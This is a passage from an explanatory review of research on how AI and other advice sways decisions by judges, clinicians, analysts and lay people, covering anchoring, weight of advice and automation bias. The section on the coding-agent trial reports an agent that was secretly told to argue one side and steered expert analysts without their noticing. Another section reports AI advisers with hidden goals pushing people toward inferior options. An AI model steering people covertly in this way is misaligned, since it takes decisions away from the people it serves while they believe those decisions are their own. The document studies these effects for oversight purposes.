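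Psychologists usually report such results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, calculate a d of 0.83 for the irrelevant source (42 participants), 0.71 for the announced random number (39) and 0.80 for the dice (52). By convention, a d of 0.8 is large, but the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the dice experiment runs from about 0.2 to 1.4.

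The same meta-analysis pools 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. Its two averages correspond to two of the quantities defined for the lender. The provision effect, which compares people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, has an average d of 0.58. The content effect, which compares people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one, has an average d of 0.91. Results vary widely, even among experts: in two experiments with international arbitrators, the content effect was 1.75 in one and between 0.03 and 0.36 in the other. Bystranowski and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak results may have stayed unpublished, and preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the anchor's relevance influence how strongly it affects judgments.

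Anchoring itself is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from many fields, reports an average of 0.825 on a nearly identical scale, and the average stays large after corrections for publication bias. However, the effect is smaller or absent when the number is random or when people see it only incidentally. This raises some doubt about the dice experiment, which apparently has no published direct replication.

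The known replication failures concern claims related to the basic anchoring effect. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two large preregistered attempts that found no effect from numbers shown too briefly to notice. Another entry, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, records a replication that reproduced anchoring but did not confirm that forewarning people changes how far they adjust from an anchor. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reports that strong early results in research on prices were followed by weaker and less consistent ones.

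The weakest results in this literature come from random or incidental anchors, so they don't tell us much about AI scores, which are neither. A bigger difficulty is that the legal studies all measure numerical decisions, such as months in prison or sums of money, whereas many officials make yes-or-no decisions. Whether anchoring affects those too depends on how it works, which psychologists dispute. On one account, an anchor makes people think of facts that fit it, which could also change a yes-or-no decision. On another, an anchor changes only the number people use to express their impression, not the impression itself. If so, a high score might lengthen a sentence without making anyone more likely to convict.

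### The judge-advisor design

Most experiments on AI advice use a design from research on human advisers, in which the "judge" is simply whoever makes the decision. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical version with 348 crowd workers, in which one of the tasks was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each trial had three steps:

1. The participant read a short profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence in it.
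2. The participant saw an AI prediction with a short explanation, and had to pick out the features that the explanation mentioned.
3. The participant made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

The second step ensures that people read the advice, which can't be guaranteed in an office. Some participants received predictions from three or five AI systems, each correct in 70% of cases. Participants were more accurate with three systems than with one, but no more accurate with five than with three. Unanimous advice led people to follow the systems even when the systems were wrong, and this pressure was weaker when one system disagreed.

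For numerical judgements, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer first estimates an applicant's chance of default at 20%, the AI system estimates 50%, and the officer settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(50 − 20), or 0.33. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the advice and 1 if the officer adopts it fully. If the bank refuses applicants above 40%, this applicant gets the loan with or without the advice. An officer who moves from 38% to 42% after the same advice also has a weight of 0.33, but that applicant is now refused. We therefore can't calculate the share of decisions changed from the weight of advice unless we also know where the estimates lie relative to the cut-off.

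The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, although advice that confirms an official's view may still persuade the official to stop checking. When the advice is close to the first estimate, a small change can produce a large weight. An officer who starts at 48%, hears 50% and ends at 53% has a weight of 2.5. Researchers usually truncate such values to the range from 0 to 1, which also sets the weight to zero for people who moved away from the advice, making them indistinguishable from people who ignored it. An average weight of 0.33 may mean that everyone moved a third of the way to the advice, or that one person in three adopted it and the others ignored it.

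In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the computer scientists Green and Chen (2019) compared ways of presenting a risk score, including asking people for their own prediction first. In the experiment, 1,156 people predicted whether defendants would violate the terms of their release before trial, and 732 predicted loan defaults. Green and Chen scored the predictions from 0 to 1, with 1 as perfect. On the release task, the final predictions of participants who committed to a prediction before seeing the risk score scored 0.782, compared with 0.774 for those who saw it from the start. Predicting first also considerably reduced the differences in how strongly the risk score affected predictions about Black and white defendants.

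The first predictions were also better than those of people who never saw a score (0.772 against 0.750). Participants had apparently learned from the scores in earlier cases, so their first estimates already reflected some of the system's influence, which the weight of advice does not count. The gaps are small, but most of the field relies on this design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them collected a first answer before showing the advice.

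### How much weight advice deserves

The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel deserved a weight of zero, so any positive weight was a bias. With useful advice, a weight of zero is the mistake. Suppose the officer's estimates and the system's are both right on average, and their errors are independent. The weight that makes the combined estimate most accurate is then

best weight = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²),

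where s₁ is the typical size of the officer's errors and s₂ that of the system's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the officer is typically off by 20 points and the system by 10, it is 400/500, or 0.8. An officer with a weight of 0.6 would then be relying on the system too little, however alarming 0.6 might sound to a regulator.

People tend to give human advisers too little weight. They typically move about a third of the way toward the adviser's opinion, even though averaging the two opinions would serve them better. But in an office, errors are seldom fully independent. If an official and an AI system both rely on the same faulty medical report, combining their estimates won't remove the error it causes.

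A high weight of advice is evidence that the advice influenced people, but we also need to know how good the advice was to judge whether they were biased.

### Fractions for yes-or-no decisions

With only two options, a person cannot move part of the way. Researchers instead use the switch fraction, which is reliance as Guo and colleagues define it: the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. If researchers also know the right answer, they can divide the disagreements into two groups:

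- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose two officers each disagree with a system in 100 cases, of which the system gets 60 right and the officer 40.

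| | Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | Switch fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 45 | 10 | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| Officer B | 33 | 22 | 55% | 55% | 45% |

Both officers switch equally often, but only officer A can tell good advice from bad. Officer B switches in 55% of cases whether the system is right or wrong, so the last two columns for B add up to 100%. A total above 100% indicates some ability to tell good advice from bad.

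In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, participants followed the advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether its sources agreed or not. The extra information made the advice more persuasive without helping people spot its errors, and a switch fraction alone would have shown only the increase in reliance.

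Calculating either fraction requires a known right answer. Car prices and past defendants' cases have one, but whether someone's illness justifies long-term care may be a matter of judgement on which experienced officials differ.

### Lay predictions about bail

The experiments that most resemble public decisions ask ordinary people to assess defendants. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, each predicted whether 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they made a prediction, saw a program's prediction, and predicted again. They knew the program was right 68% of the time.

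Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions (7.6%) after receiving the advice. Their rate of agreement with the advice rose by less, 5.6 points (from 71.7% to 77.3%), because 340 predictions moved towards the advice and 50 moved away from it. No control group reconsidered its predictions without advice, so participants may have made some of the 390 changes anyway.

Participants had disagreed with the program in 1,458 cases and switched in 340 of them, a switch fraction of 23%. The program changed few predictions because participants already agreed with it in most cases and usually kept their own prediction when they did not. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%.

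In follow-up experiments, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told some participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, and paid others for correct predictions. Neither feedback nor payment for accuracy made participants more responsive to the advice, but paying them to agree with the program did. With only 20 people in each group, moderate effects could easily have gone undetected. The effect of paying for agreement is still a warning to any office that makes it harder to override a recommendation than to follow it, for example by requiring written justification only for overrides.

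An earlier experiment by the same pair who tested the loan and release predictions seems to point the other way. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had 554 people estimate, in steps of ten percentage points, how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date. Chance determined whether a participant saw a risk score. Nobody gave a first estimate, so the researchers used the average estimate of the group without the score in its place:

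influence = (average with score − average without score) / (score − average without score)

The average influence was 0.61, or 61% of the distance from the unaided average to the score. This average excludes 112 of the 500 defendants, for whom the score and the unaided average were less than five points apart.

We cannot compare 0.61 with 7.6% directly. The first measures how far estimates moved where there was room to move, and the second is the share of yes-or-no answers that changed among all cases, including those where the person and the program agreed from the start. Green and Chen's data show how much the two kinds of measure can differ. With a cut-off of 50% for high risk, 17.7% of predictions made without the score wrongly rated defendants who complied with the terms of their release as high risk, compared with 14.8% of predictions made with it. A score with an influence of 0.61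 thus lowered this error rate by about three percentage points. More predictions than that may have changed, since some changes probably cancelled out, but many estimates must also have moved without crossing the 50% cut-off.

The two experiments also differed in ways that could affect reliance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had participants commit to an answer first and told them the program's modest accuracy in every case. Green and Chen did neither, and they paid participants for accurate estimates. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, an experiment on 878 Americans with jury experience, found that warnings about the program changed people's estimates of the risk of reoffending but not their decisions on bail. This again suggests that estimates change more easily than decisions.

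Green and Chen's participants would probably have made more accurate estimates if they had given the score more weight, since the few who reported following it completely earned the highest average reward. The score's influence, which averaged 0.61, also differed by the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the unaided average, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, so the same increase in the score raised people's estimates more for Black defendants. An authority checking for discrimination would miss this difference if it looked only at the average influence.

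### When people stop saying "I don't know"

All these measures assume that the person has an answer of their own. Officials often have none, and the right response may then be to postpone the decision or ask for another report. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test how AI advice affects whether people admit that they don't know. They asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose questions that the language model used in the experiments almost always answered wrongly.

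In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. By the formula for the range, access to the AI changed whether people answered in at least 30% and at most 42% of cases. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it would in most office software, and the share of the time people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

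The additional answers were mostly wrong. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. The AI must have led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, as well as to questions they would have left unanswered. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

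Marcoccia and colleagues then paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, so declining was the sensible choice for anyone unsure. Participants consulted the AI slightly less and answered more accurately. They also declined somewhat more often in two of the three experiments, but never in more than 8% of cases when AI was available, compared with 21% to 41% without it. Ten cents is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to defend a decision in court, which an official might face.

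The advice in these experiments was nearly always wrong, so they cannot show whether useful advice has the same effect. If the advice were usually right, declining less often would be reasonable. But the experiments suggest that an AI summary, like a fraud flag, could affect a claimant without changing the final decision to grant or refuse the claim. For example, an official who would have asked a specialist for a second report may instead refuse the claim at once.

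### From crowd workers to officials

Most of this evidence comes from people who do not make such decisions for a living. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using novices by arguing that judges differ in their experience with risk scores and in their local attitudes to detention, which could distort the comparison. This is not a strong argument, because random assignment would balance such differences among judges too. The practical reasons for using crowd workers are better, since they are cheap and available in large numbers, and their answers do not affect whether anyone is jailed.

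Experiments with lay participants can establish that a way of presenting advice affects judgement, and they are good for comparing presentations. They are much less informative about how large the effect is when judges and officials use advice at work. Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts that the score used, plus the defendant's race and gender. They had almost no other information to weigh against the score, so deferring to it made sense. A judge also hears the lawyers and sees the defendant, and an official may have dealt with the claimant before. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, makes the same point about simplified information and concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions.

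Laboratory figures may sometimes understate how much officials rely on advice. Crowd workers have no backlog, and no supervisor asks them why they departed from the recommendation. An official with forty files a day has less time to form an independent view than someone who spends twenty minutes on 25 short profiles. Expertise may make officials more resistant to advice while workload makes them less so, and researchers cannot determine which effect is larger from a sample of crowd workers. They can test the effect of expertise by giving professionals deliberately altered advice, but these experiments usually do not reproduce the workload.

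## Experiments that give professionals manipulated AI advice

An official and an AI system may reach the same decision because they read the same file. Researchers can rule this out by choosing the AI's advice without regard to the file, for example by flipping a coin between two options. If people then tend to choose the option the AI recommends, the advice must be the cause, because nothing in the case affected which option that was.

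The coin also gives the agreement rate a known baseline, which an office's log lacks, because someone who ignores the AI will still match it half the time. Let a be the share of people who choose option A when the AI favours A, and b the share who choose A when the AI favours B. The content effect is a − b. If half of the people are in each group, then

share who follow the AI = (a + 1 − b) / 2 = 50% + half the content effect.

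Researchers can also have the AI give deliberately wrong advice and count the errors it causes, but this requires cases with a known right answer. Randomly choosing which of two defensible options the AI recommends doesn't require one, so that design suits decisions that rest on judgement. Neither design shows what people would have decided without AI, unless a further group works alone.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

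Anthropic makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs for users. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to such an agent still make the important decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professionals who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a measure.

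Each participant used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises a voluntary advisory service for farms. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the trial, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for the five decisions participants faced.

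| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare their productivity levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare how their productivity changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | Farms enrolled in the service | All member farms |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally | By production |
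| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the researchers told the agent the result in a hidden instruction. The instruction also required the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

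On the first four decisions, which concern the analysis, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. The content effect was 72 percentage points, the value the formula gives for that share. If the two options were equally popular overall, 86% of participants chose option A when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured option B. In that case, at least 72% of these decisions would have changed if the agent had favoured the other option, and exactly 72% if favouring an option never led anyone to choose the opposite one.

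The agent achieved this without deceiving anyone about the data. It argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and on 77% the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. Many participants probably had no view at that point, so the agent more often gave them an opinion than changed one they already held.

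The agent could also change opinions. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. That was 53 points more than when the agent happened to agree with them, which implies that only about 7% switched in that case. The 53-point difference is a content effect for people who already had a position. Lay participants in the bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues switched in only 23% of disagreements, but they received a bare prediction from a program they knew was often wrong, whereas the analysts argued with a capable agent about two reasonable options.

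### How the early choices settled the recommendation

The agent's lean had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend extending the service when the agent favoured extending it rather than ending it. This difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.069). With only 50 participants, the data are compatible with no direct effect and also with one of 30 points.

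The 17 points measure only the effect of the fifth coin flip. The first four flips could also affect the recommendation by changing the estimate the analyst based it on, so this result alone doesn't show that the analysts kept control of the decision that mattered.

Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6%, but yield per unit of cost by only 2%, because enrolled farms spend more on fertiliser. The 6% gain clears the board's threshold, so an analyst who measures yield per hectare has good reason to recommend extending the service, while one who measures yield per unit of cost has equally good reason to recommend ending it. At the last step, when the analyst makes a recommendation, an agent can change the outcome only by persuading the analyst to go against their own figures.

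If half the analysts obtain each estimate, and one in ten of those whose estimate contradicts the agent's final recommendation switches to that recommendation, then 55% of analysts recommend extending the service when the agent favours extending it and 45% when the agent favours ending it. This is a direct effect of 10 percentage points. The agent's advice on what to measure has a much larger effect. It shifts the share of analysts who choose a given measure by 72 points, and analysts with the higher estimate are 90 points more likely to recommend extending the service, so it shifts the share who recommend extending by 0.72 × 90, or about 65 points. In mediation analysis terms, most of the agent's influence in this example is indirect.

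The trial produced evidence of such a pattern. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the four leans on the analytical decisions to predict whether each participant would recommend extending or ending the service. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Since coin flips set the leans, the participants' skill or prior opinions cannot explain the connection.

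The 82% is less reliable than the 72 points because four leans with two options each can combine in 16 ways. That leaves about three participants per combination, so a prediction can easily reflect chance patterns. The trial also tested whether the agent could get participants to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, but it could well be due to chance (p = 0.110).

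Even so, the result fits poorly with the Commission's draft, which treats an output's closeness to the final decision as a sign of influence and a specific recommendation as decisive. In this trial, the choices that appeared to influence the outcome most came well before the recommendation. They were not preparatory tasks in the Commission's sense, because choosing what counts as productivity is an evaluation. But a summariser also makes choices about what to include, and an official who decides independently on the basis of the summary still depends on those choices.

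### What the analysts believed about their own decisions

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences, and participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

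Participants may not have been deceiving themselves when they gave these answers. When asked why they measured yield per hectare, people naturally give a reason rather than say where they heard it, and a person who finds an argument convincing may fairly regard the conclusion as their own. But the answers can't show that participants decided independently, because they could have given the same good reasons whichever side the coin had assigned to the agent. Turner draws a similar conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI.

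In an older experiment, described in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced their valuations as strongly as they influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

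### Whether following the agent was a mistake

Both options were defensible in each of the analytical decisions, so following the agent did little or no harm to the quality of the analysis. The agent was also good at the job. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. A busy analyst might reasonably accept the agent's choices on such decisions and save effort for questions where a wrong answer is possible.

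This defence works for a single analysis but less well for an institution. If two recommendations are equally defensible, which one prevails depends on who made the earlier choices. Fifty analysts working independently will have varied preferences, but if they all use the same agent, its tendencies may decide nearly every case, and the analysts' agreement will look like a professional consensus. A reviewer who checks each analysis for errors will not notice the agent's influence, because none of the choices is an error.

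People follow advice less often when it is bad, but they still follow it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advice on everyday financial and emotional problems. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. These advisers increased the preference for inferior options by up to 38 points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful. Both effects are smaller than 72 points, which suggests that the quality of the options limits an adviser's influence, although the participants were not selected for their expertise and the tasks were quite different.

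Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial has other limits. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, and ordinary products are not usually so deliberately one-sided. But an agent without such instructions is not neutral either. In a separate check, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. This is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it might explain the weaker results.

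### Wrong advice about simulated patients

Medical researchers more often make the AI wrong on purpose, using closed or invented cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

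The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% for the moderately experienced and from 82% to 46% for the very experienced. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced group, which had only five members, misgraded most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

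*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) also included cases without AI, so its experiment separates the provision effect of good advice from that of bad advice. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3, a difference of about 14 points between good and bad predictions. One biased model always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model relied on, which should have exposed the bias, but the images did not significantly reduce the harm.

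Language models present their advice as fluent reasoning, which may be harder to dismiss than a grade. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received correct recommendations in all six cases, and the other received deliberate errors in three. The first group's average diagnostic score was 85% and the second's was 73%, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. All the physicians had completed training in the use of AI, so such training does not prevent the problem.

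To estimate a hospital's error rate from these figures, we would also need to know how often its AI system is wrong. If a system made mistakes on 2% of mammograms and each mistake lowered accuracy by 60 points, as it did for the least experienced radiologists, it would cause about 12 wrong readings per 1,000. In the experiment, almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong. People may check a more reliable system less, so each of its mistakes could have a larger effect than in the experiment.

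### False labels and 223 physicians

An AI output can mislead without recommending anything. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told physicians that an AI system had classified patients with a fictitious disease as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to an experimental drug. Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, which the physicians could have discovered from the recoveries alone.

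Vinas and colleagues ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians after exclusions. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for everyone | Drug works for nobody |
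|---|---|---|
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The content effect of the label on treatment was about 34 points in the first experiment, so some patients missed a treatment that would have helped them. The effect was about 42 points in the second experiment, where physicians gave a useless drug and concluded that it worked.

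In the first experiment, physicians treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of those patients would recover, against 48% of the others. A physician who compared these rates would wrongly conclude that the label was correct. Only comparing the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other would reveal the mistake. In the second experiment, recovery did not depend on treatment, so both groups had the same recovery rate on average. Physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients labelled highly sensitive, so they must have been carrying over what the label had led them to expect.

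It is debatable whether this was a bias. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, had no patient histories, and may have assumed that someone had already validated the AI system. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label could have been sensible at first but argue that the final ratings should have reflected the recoveries. Their argument seems right, particularly for the second experiment, where the average physician left about 26 patients untreated and could have noticed how many recovered anyway.

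The experiment had no group without labels, so it measures only a content effect. The physicians reported their own profession through an online recruitment platform. Neither their general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was significantly affected treatment in the first experiment. An employer therefore could not have used physicians' stated trust in AI to identify those whom the labels influenced most.

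### Pathologists and the errors of a working system

Researchers who invent the AI's mistakes may invent ones that no real system would make. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) instead used a working image-recognition system, which was very accurate on about half of their images and made considerable errors on the rest. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the system's estimate. In each round, half the images had a time limit.

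The estimate matters because direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when a pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the pathologist's final estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in about 7% of all assessments made with AI. On average, the AI improved the pathologists' estimates.

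The 7% looks low next to the results from mammography partly because its denominator includes all the images on which the system was right. If the system had been on the wrong side of 25% in one image in five, 7% would mean it misled pathologists in 35% of the cases where it could have. Some of these reversals may also have had causes other than the AI, since no control group made the second estimate without it.

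Rosbach and colleagues also found that the pathologist's first estimate influenced the final figure only slightly more than the AI's estimate did. They call this a moderate anchoring effect, but giving the two estimates equal weight would be right if they were equally accurate and independent.

For individual assessments they used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

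reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The variant avoids extreme values but doesn't account for the direction of the change. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 60% and then settles on 30% has moved away from the advice, yet the formula gives 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25. Part of the measured reliance may therefore be disagreement, or ordinary variation between two looks at the same image.

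### Expertise, time pressure and order

Expertise protected the radiologists who read mammograms, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI's estimates. But in the trial with the coding agent, neither research experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect. The physicians who were given false labels made the same mistakes as the internet users in an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*.

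The most likely explanation is that expertise helps when experts can check the advice against something they understand better than novices do. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but a physician has no special knowledge of an invented disease, and an analyst who checks the agent's argument for measuring yield per hectare will find that it is good. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) observed 20 professionals with varying data-science skills as they worked on a hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up speed to break the task down and inspect the agent's work. Such inspection can catch an invalid solution, but it gives experts no reason to reject a valid one that the agent favored over other valid options.

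Experts can even have more to lose from computer advice than less skilled people. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. If the researchers chose these six by their unaided results on the same images, some decline was likely anyway, because an exceptionally high score usually includes some luck.

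Experts may also give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they underweighted the predictions. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although both may draw on the same image. These findings are compatible with the results on automation bias, because a radiologist can ignore good advice on one patient and follow bad advice on the next, and the average weight given to advice does not show either mistake.

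Only the experiment with pathologists varied time pressure. The time limit did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the influence of the AI's estimate. Earlier findings are mixed on whether people rely on automation more or less under time pressure. The analysts in the coding-agent trial had about an hour and still followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, so giving officials more time per file may not be enough to make their decisions independent.

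None of these experiments randomly varied whether people saw the advice before or after forming a view, so the evidence on order is indirect. The physicians saw each label before deciding, as they would in most clinical software. The pathologists first gave their own estimates, but after two weeks they had probably forgotten most of them, so the AI could still anchor their second estimates. Such a gap is a useful compromise for researchers who need a first decision but don't want people to defend it.

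The best comparison comes from the coding agent, whose content effect was 72 points overall and 53 points among participants who had already taken a side. The difference may overstate the benefit of stating an opinion first, because people who speak up early may know more or hold firmer views. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should ask for the user's opinion before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option. The 53-point effect suggests that asking first would leave much of the agent's influence. Presenting both arguments might reduce that influence more, since it came largely from arguing for only one option, but the trial did not test this.

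## Trials that withhold the AI output at random in courts and child protection

Researchers can't tell a judge something false about a person who may go to jail, but they can randomize whether the judge sees a genuine risk score. In such a trial, professionals decide real cases with all the other information their job provides. Imai and colleagues describe their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first to test in the field how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions. Trials in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

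### The Dane County trial

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge holds a first hearing and sets the terms of release until the case ends. The judge can choose a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, or cash bail, where the person must deposit money before release. This choice does not fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay their bail and some with a signature bond are still held, for example at the request of immigration authorities.

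The advisory output is the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use. According to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, scientists developed it from past data with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It has nine inputs, namely the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Race and gender are not among them. From these inputs it computes three scores:

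- the risk that the person will fail to appear in court, from 1 to 6
- the risk of a new crime, from 1 to 6
- a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime

A second formula, which each jurisdiction adapts to its own resources and values, turns the scores into a bail recommendation. The software is very simple by current standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights appear to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

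From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew the pending numbers, so a prosecutor could not steer a case into one group. This was alternation rather than true random assignment, but the two groups were alike in their recorded characteristics.

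In both groups, the judge had a good deal of other information. A police officer's sworn statement described the events that led to the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes told the judge how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the person's record.

Besides a recommendation, the printout listed the person's age and the events in their criminal history that had produced the scores. A judge who imposed cash bail after reading it may have been responding to a list of missed court dates rather than to the score. The trial measures the effect of the whole printout, so it cannot separate the effect of the scores and recommendation from the effect of the listed facts. The difference would matter under the AI Act, because the Commission's draft treats supplying existing facts as harmless and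 recommending an outcome as decisive.

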